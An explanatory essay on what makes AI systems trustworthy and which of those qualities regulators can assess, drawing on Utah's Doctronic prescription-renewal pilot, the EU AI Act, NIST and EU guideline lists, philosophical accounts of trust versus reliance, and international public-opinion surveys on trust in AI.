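# What makes an AI system trustworthy, and which of those qualities a regulator can assess

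## What trust, trustworthiness and regulatory assessment mean

"Trustworthy AI" is a common term in law and policy for artificial intelligence that deserves the confidence of the people it affects. People disagree about what earns that confidence. Some look for reliability or fairness in the system itself, while others look for a human who can overrule it, someone who is accountable for the harm it does, or a competent and honest developer. Governments have begun to write several of these qualities into law, and officials who must permit or refuse a system then need a way to establish that those qualities are present. Some qualities can matter a great deal to the public even though officials have no way to check them.

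### A prescription chatbot in Utah

In January 2026 the US state of Utah let an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic start renewing prescriptions. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how it works. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about medical history. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients they review the decisions afterwards.

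The patient, the state and the company each need to be sure of something different. A patient needs to know that this renewal is safe for them today. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, told Perrone that many patients' circumstances have changed when he sees them again after six months. The pilot's list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed.

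The state has to consider how often the chatbot errs across all patients, how serious the errors are, and whether anyone would report them to the state. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Where the chatbot and the supervising clinicians had disagreed, the company's own analysis rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

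Doctronic needs legal protection. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. Doctronic could have this legal assurance even if its chatbot turned out to be mediocre.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in roughly 6.5% of all cases, the chatbot recommended a renewal that the doctor disagreed with. Doctors can stop those renewals while they review first, but once they review afterwards, the patient may already have the drug. At the same rate, that could happen in about 65 of every 1,000 requests.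 Many of these disagreements may be harmless, and the doctors, who work for Doctronic, may sometimes be wrong. An official could reasonably call the rate tolerable, but the patient with a new ulcer learns almost nothing from it about their own case.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude in which a person or a public accepts being vulnerable to someone or something. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews how psychologists and philosophers define trust. The psychological definition it identifies as most influential (Mayer and colleagues, 1995) adds that people who trust another party expect it to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor it. In that model, people trust a party more when they perceive ability, goodwill and integrity in it. Those perceptions can be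 wrong, so trust can be misplaced.

A person or thing is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. In a short essay, Kara points out that people may reject or fear even a highly trustworthy system.

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, as people do when they use a lift. It requires no belief about the thing's motives or duties. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra condition, often that betrayal is possible, and they dispute whether a machine can meet that condition.

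Baltes and colleagues also report a distinction between well-grounded and justified trust. Trust is well-grounded when it matches how trustworthy the other party is, and justified when it rests on good evidence. Someone who trusts a system because of favourable performance reports has justified trust, but it is not well-grounded if the reports are forged. Someone who correctly guesses that a system is trustworthy has well-grounded trust without justification. Regulators often rely on reports too, and a public that trusts a system because a regulator approved it is one step further from the system itself.

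### How regulators assess a technology

Regulators have several methods, which differ in what the assessor examines and when.

Aviation authorities approve the design of a new aircraft model before it enters service. They examine the design and the manufacturer's evidence for it, then grant a type certificate. Aircraft built later must match the approved design. This process works well when the design doesn't change.

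An assessor can instead certify a process by examining how an organisation works. The EU's AI Act offers this route for biometric systems such as remote facial recognition. Under the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, the provider's quality management system and technical documentation can be assessed by a "notified body", an outside organisation with official authority to carry out such checks. The reasoning is that a firm with sound procedures will tend to produce sound products, which is plausible but less direct than examining the product.

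Conformity assessment is a check that a product meets the legal requirements for sale. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including software that ranks job applicants, the original text (European Union, 2024) has the provider do this check alone, with no notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps: the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies its own design and development process. A provider that does this conscientiously may well find and fix faults, but outsiders have only its word that it did so.

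Licensing an operator means giving permission to whoever uses the technology or performs the service. US states, for example, license doctors only after years of training and testing. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human, and argued that an AI prescriber should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

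Finally, a system can be monitored after its release. According to the European Commission, the AI Act has public authorities watch the market once a high-risk system is on sale, while providers do their own monitoring. Both providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) report serious incidents.

The Utah pilot fits none of these neatly. The state's AI office says that such an agreement is not an endorsement or approval of the technology, and the federal Food and Drug Administration told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. While a doctor signs off each renewal, the old system of licensing operators still provides most of the protection. When the doctor moves to reviewing renewals afterwards, the patient depends mainly on surveillance. Bressman objects that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch. "Mostly they're accepting the company's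 word on good faith," he said. Utah has since moved some way towards outside checking. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that further health care pilots were starting with outside evaluators.

### Official lists of trustworthy qualities

Whichever method a regulator uses, it needs to know what to look for. Two official lists have shaped most of the discussion. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contains seven requirements presented by an expert group that the Commission had appointed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards, published seven characteristics in the *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) chapter of its risk management framework. NIST is now revising the framework.

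The lists overlap a good deal. They also put very different kinds of thing side by side, as a rough sorting makes visible.

| What the item concerns | European Commission expert group | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| How the system performs | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| How it treats people and their data | Privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
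| What people can find out about it | Transparency | Transparent (paired with accountable); explainable and interpretable |
| What people and institutions around it do | Human agency and oversight; accountability | Accountable |
| Its effect on the world at large | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item |

Reliability is the quality closest to ordinary engineering. NIST takes its definition from an international standard, under which an item is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can specify the time and conditions and run a test. By contrast, the expert group's version of accountability includes accessible redress for people whom a system has harmed, and testing the model can't show whether a court or an ombudsman would hear their case. A single quality can also cover both the system and the company's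 conduct. Under fairness, the expert group asks developers to avoid unfair bias, which depends partly on the system's outputs, and to involve stakeholders throughout the system's life, which depends on how the company works.

NIST observes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is. On this view, transparency is valuable largely because it lets someone check the other qualities, so a regulator who counts it as a separate quality may be counting those qualities twice.

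NIST acknowledges that accountability and transparency concern an organisation's internal processes and the system's external setting as well as the system itself. It also says that the characteristics can conflict, for instance when a technique that protects privacy lowers accuracy, and that its framework does not settle how to weigh them against each other. The expert group followed its guidelines with a detailed checklist in 2020, but it is meant for self-assessment. Kara worries that frameworks of this sort turn trustworthiness into a checklist or a branding tool.

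### The EU AI Act

The European Union has carried much of its list into binding law. Smuha and Morandini, in *Trustworthy AI through regulation?*, trace the requirements for high-risk systems in the Commission's 2021 proposal back to the expert group's seven. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four tiers, with duties that grow with the risk:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. For the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2026.
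- High risk. This tier covers safety components of products such as surgical robots, and a list of sensitive uses that includes exam scoring, recruitment, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions.
- Transparency risk. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and certain AI-generated content must carry a label.
- Minimal or no risk. Spam filters and most other systems in use today fall here, and the Act adds no rules for them.

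Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for other systems. If one of these models may pose systemic risks, its developer must assess and mitigate them.

For high-risk systems, the Commission lists duties on risk assessment, dataset quality, logging, documentation, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of the expert group's requirements reappear in some form in this list. Societal and environmental well-being does not, perhaps because it is hard to say what documents a provider could use to prove it.

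None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, an employer in the EU can buy software that ranks applicants even if its maker has not done even the self-assessment required under the Act, although other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply. The amendment also extends a grace period to every unit of a type and model already on the market before the duties begin, as long as the design remains unchanged. A significant change triggers the full duties. Aircraft certificates work in the same way, but this approach may be awkward for software that its makers update often.

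The legislators said they delayed because member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities and because the technical standards setting out how providers could comply were late. The EU had agreed on what high-risk systems should be like well before it agreed on how to show that a system met those requirements.

### Four questions about any quality

A quality is assessable if an outsider can establish it well enough to grant or refuse permission on that basis. This is separate from how much weight the quality should have. Four questions help decide whether a quality is assessable, and a "no" has different consequences for each.

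1. Is there an agreed measure? A measure needs a quantity and a threshold. In Utah, agreement with a doctor is a quantity, but someone still has to decide whether 91% is good enough, and whether the patient's later health would be a better thing to count. NIST leaves the choice of both metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Where people cannot agree on a measure, a regulator can still say no to an applicant, but two officials with the same file may decide differently.

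2. Can an outsider obtain the evidence? Utah's early figures came from Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an independent review. Legislators can often turn a "no" into a "yes" here by giving the regulator powers of access. The EU's AI Office, for example, can request technical documentation on general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Access is no help if the evidence does not exist inside the company either.

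3. Does evidence gathered before release predict behaviour in use? As of July 2026 the only published study of Doctronic's technology was a paper by the company's scientists, which compared the chatbot's diagnoses with those of doctors in 500 telehealth consultations and found a match in 80%. Diagnosis is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. Even a good trial of refills might not carry over fully, since patients could learn which answers get them their drugs. If early evidence predicts poorly, the regulator has to lean on surveillance after release, and some of what it learns will come from harm to patients.

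4. Is faking the evidence harder than complying? Nothing suggests that Doctronic has falsified anything, but a rule has to work for less scrupulous applicants too. A written policy on human oversight costs about the same to produce whether or not the staff follow it. An unannounced test by an independent laboratory is much harder to cheat. Where faking is the cheaper course, a dishonest developer gets the same certificate as an honest one for less money, and the public's trust in that certificate is justified without being well-grounded.

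## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Several philosophers hold that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, however well it works, because only people, and perhaps organisations, can be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines, called their guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", as Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues recount in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023). If he is right, an official cannot establish that a system is trustworthy, because no machine could be. The official could still test the system's reliability and ask whether the company behind it deserves trust.

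### The argument that trusting AI is a category mistake

Most versions of the argument start from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) by the moral philosopher Annette Baier. She mentions that Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his routine had nothing to do with them. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, but people can rely on others without it. For example, after someone has poisoned goods on a shop's shelves, customers with no other shop may still buy food there, counting on the guards to frighten off the poisoner.

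*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the distinction between trust and reliance to AI. It compares three accounts of trust. On all three, the truster has confidence in the other party, believes it competent and is vulnerable to what it does. The "rational" account requires nothing more. The "affective" account adds that the trusted party acts out of goodwill, and the "normative" account adds that it has a moral commitment to the truster. On these last two accounts, the truster may feel betrayed if things go wrong.

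A passenger in a driverless car can meet the three shared conditions. But Ryan thinks that if the car fails, the fitting reaction is disappointment, as with a broken lift. He also denies that the rational account describes trust at all. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict and rely on his behaviour, but it would be odd to say they trust him.

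Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. To trust someone is to do more than rely on them.
2. The extra element is goodwill in the trusted party, or a commitment that it can be blamed for breaking.
3. An AI system has no goodwill, and nobody can sensibly blame it.
4. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

This is different from saying that AI systems are untrustworthy. A person can be untrustworthy because they are malicious, but on this argument it makes no sense to ask whether a machine is malicious, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is.

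The claim that AI lacks goodwill has met less resistance than the rest. Ryan's reason is that nothing matters to the system, even if its programmers have taught it to imitate emotion. Writing in 2020, he considered only narrow AI, built for specific tasks, because he regarded general AI as speculative. Today's general-purpose models do far more, but his reason doesn't depend on the range of tasks. A system could become much more capable without coming to care about anyone or to answer for what it does. A chatbot telling a user that it cares is weak evidence that it does, since a model trained on human writing could produce that sentence whether or not it cared.

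Some philosophers require less for trust. Mark Coeckelbergh, for instance, speaks of "quasi-trust" in machines that merely appear to people as social partners. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced and may deceive people about what the machine can do. A regulator need not settle this dispute, because there is no accepted test for goodwill in a machine, and goodwill could not be a licence condition anyway. It is more practical to ask what trust adds to reliance, since an inspector would check different things depending on the answer.

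### Rival accounts of what trust requires

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, the philosopher Katherine Hawley held that trust requires the trusted party to have a commitment, whatever its motives, rather than goodwill. In one of her examples, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work, and someone else relies on the leftovers. That person goes hungry on the day the colleague finishes the food, but cannot complain of betrayal, because the colleague never committed to sharing. Hawley's account fits dealings with strangers better than Baier's does. A patient can trust a surgeon who feels nothing for them, provided the surgeon takes the duties of the job seriously.

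Lewendon-Evans, reviewing Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy* (2019), finds it distinctive that Hawley also uses commitment to explain distrust and betrayal. For Hawley, to distrust someone is to think that they have a commitment and to expect them not to meet it. The colleague has made no commitment about lunch, so nobody need trust or distrust them over it.

A chatbot can print the words "I promise", but nobody can hold it to them, so on Hawley's account an AI system can still only be relied on, not trusted. A regulator applying this account would instead check whether the promises made by the developer and the deployer are specific enough to break, and whether each company is able to keep them. That evidence is much easier to obtain than evidence of goodwill. However, a company could do well on this test by promising very little, so the regulator would have to set minimum commitments.

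Onora O'Neill, also a philosopher, thinks inquiry into trust is fruitless unless it is tied to trustworthiness. As Ho and Caals explain in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024), she asks for evidence of honesty, competence and reliability, so that people can decide whether to trust. Tests and service records can provide evidence of a system's competence and reliability. Honesty is a quality of the people who make claims about the system, and an inspector could check it by comparing what a company told its customers with its internal results.

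O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, expects competent people with the same evidence to agree about how reliable someone is, but not about whether to trust them. If she is right, reliability is a suitable basis for a permit, because two officials with the same file should reach the same decision. Each member of the public still decides whether to trust the system.

The model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) resembles O'Neill's list, though they wanted to explain why people in organisations trust one another. In their model, ability is skill in the matter at hand, benevolence is a wish to do well by the truster apart from any profit in it, and integrity is keeping to principles that the truster accepts. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) describes a comparable model for machines, which covers how well the machine performs, how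 it works, and what its designer intended, so benevolence becomes a question about the designer.

A regulator who followed Mayer and colleagues could test ability, and could look for integrity by checking whether the company kept to its own rules when that was expensive. The regulator would probably struggle to establish that a for-profit company is benevolent. The nearest substitute may be to ask what the company would gain by treating its users badly.

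Computer scientists have tried to define trust in a way that suits software. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) keep vulnerability from the older accounts but replace goodwill with a "contract", an explicit statement of how the model should behave. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can uphold that contract. A person trusts the model to uphold the contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to its actions.

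The contract has to be explicit because speaking of trust in a model generally can mislead. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time. Suppose it scores loan applicants, and an explanation of its behaviour shows that it is right more often for some groups than for others. A loan officer who knows this can trust its answers more for those groups, although its overall accuracy has not changed.

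Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model "warranted" only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If people trust a degraded model as much as before, something else was producing their trust, perhaps a polished interface. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that people can believe a model will keep its contract for reasons unrelated to whether it will.

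For a regulator, a contract works much like an engineering specification, and the question is whether the tests cover it. Jacovi and colleagues set three conditions for relying on test data:

- The test cases must represent the cases that the model will meet in use.
- Those cases must not change much over time.
- The score must measure what the contract promises.

*Trust in AI* (2022) turns the idea into a calculation. An assessor uses evidence about a model's behaviour to estimate how likely it is to succeed on a given contract, then weighs that estimate with the likely consequences of failure to decide how much human involvement the system needs. The paper describes the likelihood as subjective, so two assessors could reach different estimates from the same evidence.

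Some of what the public expects is difficult to put into such a contract. Jacovi and colleagues went through the European expert group's requirements and listed the documentation and analytical methods that bear on each. They listed neither for fallback plans, accessibility, or telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The word "contract" is also difficult to apply to a model. Jacovi and colleagues take the idea partly from Hawley, for whom the trusted party has made a commitment, but a model has made none. They say that the term implies an obligation on the developer. In that case, the developer has promised that the model will work.

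Computational reliabilism, which the philosopher Juan Durán developed with co-authors, doesn't require commitments. It adapts a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. A doctor could therefore be justified in believing an opaque algorithm's diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues point out that, on this view, trustworthiness belongs to the algorithm's outputs rather than to the system.

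Durán and Formanek (2018) name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A regulator could ask for all four even if it could not trace how the system produced a particular output. But a process is reliable only under certain conditions, and the regulator would have to check that those conditions hold wherever doctors or others use the system.

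Ryan would call all of this reliance, and he recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Zanotti and colleagues object that too much would be lost. Their example is algorithms that detect skin cancer. These have matched or beaten doctors in testing, but some do significantly worse on dark skin, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues would keep the term "trustworthy AI" for a separate kind of trust. Like trust between people, it requires reliability and something more, and the truster is vulnerable.

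The worry about skin tone is serious, but it can be addressed without using the word "trust". A specification can require equal accuracy for all skin tones, and a detector that fails on dark skin is then unreliable at its specified job. But no specification for the algorithm can provide a person who will take responsibility for a wrong diagnosis and answer the patient's complaint.

### Trust in the people and institutions behind AI

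Ryan's own position leaves room for this kind of trust. He discusses buyers on the auction site eBay, who rely on the website and its recommendation algorithms. He argues that they trust the company and its staff to run fair procedures and deal with fraud. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) draw on African communitarian philosophy to argue, similarly, that people trust a combination of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms, and never the AI system alone. The computer scientists Bran Knowles and John Richards have made an institutional argument about the public as a whole.

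Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an organisation. Hawley was sceptical because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not carry over to groups. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) grants that she has shifted the burden of proof, but answers her with an account of trust based on commitments. This approach seems promising for companies, because they often make promises and sometimes have to defend them in court, while goodwill is harder to attribute to them.

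In an example from Ho and Caals, a patient may judge a hospital reliable because its procedures are comprehensive and up to date, yet not trust it because they doubt that the staff care about patients or will follow the procedures faithfully. An inspector can read the procedures quickly, but needs much longer to find out what the staff do when nobody is checking.

However, trust in a company can't replace evidence about its product. Much of a modern model's behaviour comes from training, so even an honest and competent developer may be wrong about what its model will do. Andreas Matthias makes a related argument, that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for it. Ryan rejects this argument because a carmaker could not excuse a crash by pointing to the car's autonomy. That is a good answer about responsibility, but a company's willingness to accept blame does not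 help anyone predict how its product will behave.

Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that if AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will then depend on something that owes them nothing. Utah's pilot moves in this direction by administrative decision when its doctors switch to reviewing renewals afterwards.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

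The EU's lawmakers applied the word "trustworthy" to AI systems anyway, and needed a legal meaning for it. Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal equated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The proposal prohibited systems with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". To ensure a high level of trustworthiness, it required high-risk systems to go through a conformity assessment before sale, so in effect a system counted as trustworthy once somebody had judged its risks acceptable.

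Laux and colleagues' main objection is that, under the proposal, developers would mostly make the judgement themselves, although they profit from the sale and citizens may see the risks quite differently. A developer could use an outside body instead, but it would choose and pay that body, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. They also argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing checks, communication and accountability, so a label attached before sale can't guarantee it. And they warn that companies can manipulate people's actual trust. If a company announces that a human is overseeing its system, people may trust the system more even if the overseer has almost no influence on the outcome.

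The best defence of the EU's choice starts from the category-mistake argument. If machines have no goodwill, a law can't require it of them, but the law can limit the harm they do. Laux and colleagues themselves accept that institutions can enforce trustworthiness, for instance through audits, but that nobody can make people trust on command.

Ho and Caals complete the defence by arguing that nobody has time to investigate every system they encounter, so the Act divides the work among providers, deployers and public authorities. Its requirements serve as "proxies of trustworthiness", which vary with the level and type of risk. They also argue that the standard proxies will not be adequate for systems still under trial, either in real-world tests or in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision. They think the Act acknowledges this by setting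 separate rules for these trials.

The adopted Act also avoids part of the criticism. It requires monitoring after sale, which partly provides the continuing checks that Laux and colleagues want. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* observes that the Act promotes the uptake of trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust. The Act is therefore less obviously an attempt to manufacture trust, although uptake presumably depends partly on trust.

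The defence is weaker on who sets the threshold. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper on two options the negotiators considered. The Commission wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the Parliament wanted to consider what was "reasonably" acceptable. According to the paper, the Parliament's approach was better suited to promoting trustworthy AI without an excessive regulatory burden. Under the text adopted in 2024, providers must reduce risks as far as technically feasible and must still judge the remaining risk acceptable. The text sets no figure, so two providers that assess themselves could in good faith reach opposite conclusions from identical test results. Acceptable risk could be assessed, but an authority would first have to say how much risk it accepts in each use.

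### Warranted distrust

Distrust of an AI system can be as reasonable as trust, though policies for trustworthy AI tend to treat it as an obstacle to be removed. Jacovi and colleagues call distrust warranted when it is caused by the model's inability to keep its contract. They consider such distrust desirable because it helps people use a flawed model only where it works. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly argues that users may rightly refuse to defer to a system with a poor track record, repeated biases or opaque training data. A developer can overcome this kind of resistance by improving the system or providing the missing evidence.

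Other reasons for distrust would remain however much the model improved. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that estimates a person's future risk of illness. Independent agencies have certified that it meets all kinds of requirements, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. They think a customer could still be justified in distrusting it, even if the insurer overcharges no one, because the insurer makes more money if the scores are too high. They add that trust and distrust can coexist, since someone might reasonably trust a system with the task it was trained for and distrust it with anything else.

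Amugongo and colleagues note that people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may rationally distrust even AI systems that comply with every formal principle. They regard this distrust as a legitimate response to injustice. A regulator who mistook it for ignorance might respond with an information campaign, which would not address the injustice.

A regulator can assess more in the insurance case. The AI Act counts health-insurance pricing as a high-risk use, so the provider of the scoring system will have to assess it. But the customer is suspicious of the insurer. A regulator could address part of that suspicion by comparing the scores with customers' later illnesses to see whether the scores are too high. Testing the system would not resolve the objection of a customer who believes that no machine should make such a decision.

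## What public trust in AI depends on

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its digital chief, Margrethe Vestager, said that trust in AI was "a must, not a nice-to-have". Governments often defend AI rules on the assumption that people will trust a technology more once the state regulates it. Surveys give this assumption some support, since people who think existing rules are adequate also tend to trust AI. It is harder to establish whether better rules would raise trust.

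### How many people trust AI

The most detailed evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by a University of Melbourne team partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG. The team surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They measured trust by asking whether people would rely on an AI system's output and share information with it.

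On this measure, 46% were willing to trust AI, including those only "somewhat willing", while 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. A larger share, 58%, saw AI systems as trustworthy. In every country, people thought better of the systems' technical ability (65% overall) than of their safety, security and ethics (52%). Someone can reasonably think a chatbot gives good answers and still not want to give it their medical history.

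Seventy per cent of respondents agreed that AI needs regulation, and 43% thought the current rules and safeguards were adequate. But 83% were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, so most were judging rules they knew little about. Their answers may reflect their general confidence in the authorities.

Trust in AI has fallen as use has grown. In 17 countries surveyed in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again two years later, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%.

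### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Newer polls show how much such figures depend on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026, all of which recruited people at random. Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI made people more excited or more concerned, and allowed them to say "equally". It found that 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned, and 37% said "equally". Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. It found that 34% expected more good and 55% more harm, while only about a tenth gave neither answer.

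The share of Americans with a positive view of AI was 9% or 34%, depending largely on which other answers the survey offered, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. A politician could accurately quote Pew's figures to argue that the public had turned against AI, or Quinnipiac's to argue that it was divided.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that nearly equal numbers of people were excited and nervous about AI, and that they were often the same people. A survey question that makes people choose between the two feelings hides this overlap.

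None of these questions is about trust in the sense of accepting vulnerability. A person can worry about what AI will do to jobs and still rely on it for directions. Questions that mention trust need to specify who is using the AI and for what. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, and subtracted distrust from trust. The net scores were +16 for themselves, +5 for their friends, −14 for AI companies and −18 for large technology companies.

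Small differences in how a survey describes medical AI can affect how much people say they trust it. In the Melbourne survey, health care was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries, and 52% of people overall were willing to trust it. But Pew's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and only 30% were comfortable. The surveys differ in year and country, but also in what they described. In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues told people that the AI would inform decisions about diagnosis and treatment, which suggests that a doctor still decides. Pew's wording left that open, and its respondents largely wanted a human to review what the AI did. A regulator who read only one of these surveys could reach opposite conclusions about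 whether patients would accept Utah's prescription chatbot, depending on which one it was.

### A statistical model of what drives trust

Gillespie and colleagues used respondents' answers to estimate which beliefs are most strongly associated with trust when all are considered together. Their method, structural equation modelling, also allows for indirect links. For example, a belief may be associated with trust, which may in turn be associated with acceptance of AI in society.

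| Factor | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions: current safeguards are sufficient, and organisations will develop and use AI in the public interest | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Benefits that people expect from AI | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Knowledge of AI, training in it and confidence in using it | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Risks that concern people | −0.08 | −0.05 |

If these coefficients are standardised, as is usual in such models, a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the institutional factor, but the same on the other three factors, would score 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust. The link between trust and acceptance is 0.43. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between institutions and acceptance, through trust, of about 0.27, which is larger than the direct link of 0.17. For benefits, the indirect link of about 0.10 is smaller than the direct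 link of 0.22. Many people seem to accept AI because they expect to gain from it, whether or not they trust it.

Because the model's figure for knowledge is small, there is little reason to expect that teaching people about AI will win much trust, though governments and companies often propose it.

The 0.62 figure does not isolate the effect of regulation. The institutional factor combines two beliefs, and the second covers confidence in technology companies, universities and hospitals as well as governments. The questions about safeguards also overlap with trust. One asks whether there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, and a person who trusts AI would almost certainly agree. Since everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, it may also be that people who already like AI assume somebody is regulating it properly.

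Gillespie and colleagues' comparison over time adds to the doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, people's average rating of the adequacy of AI rules did not change, but their trust in AI fell, so the fall was probably not caused by a loss of faith in the rules. The researchers suggest that trust fell because people had learned more about the limits of AI by using it.

Still, the institutional finding also appeared in a British government study of digital technology in the COVID-19 pandemic, described in Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022). In that study, trust in the rules governing technology was the strongest predictor of whether people saw a role for it in the pandemic response, stronger than whether they thought it would work. This too is a correlation, but it comes from a different survey about a different kind of technology.

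### The argument that the public trusts institutions

Before most of these surveys, Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, had argued on theoretical grounds that public trust in AI must depend on institutions. Their argument has five steps:

1. Most people do not choose AI. Companies and officials use it to make decisions about them, often without their knowledge. They are subject to AI, and cannot express distrust by refusing to buy it.

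2. People could not judge individual systems even if they tried. The usual model of trust, from Mayer and colleagues, has a person form a belief about the other party, decide whether to accept a risk, and then act. A member of the public lacks the expertise for the first stage, often cannot tell what the risks are at the second, and has no real choice at the third. There are also far too many systems.

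3. People in modern societies already handle this problem by trusting institutions. A hospital patient takes a person in a white coat for a doctor, without asking to see a certificate. The patient counts on the system to have ways of keeping its members trustworthy.

4. This kind of trust requires signs that people can read, norms that they see enforced, and officials with enough power to enforce them. It is stronger when those officials are themselves subject to checks. If rule-breakers go unpunished, the norms lose their legitimacy.

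5. AI had none of this in a developed form, so the public had good reason to distrust it. The remedy is to have expert outside auditors examine documentation of each system, with the authority to stop the bad ones.

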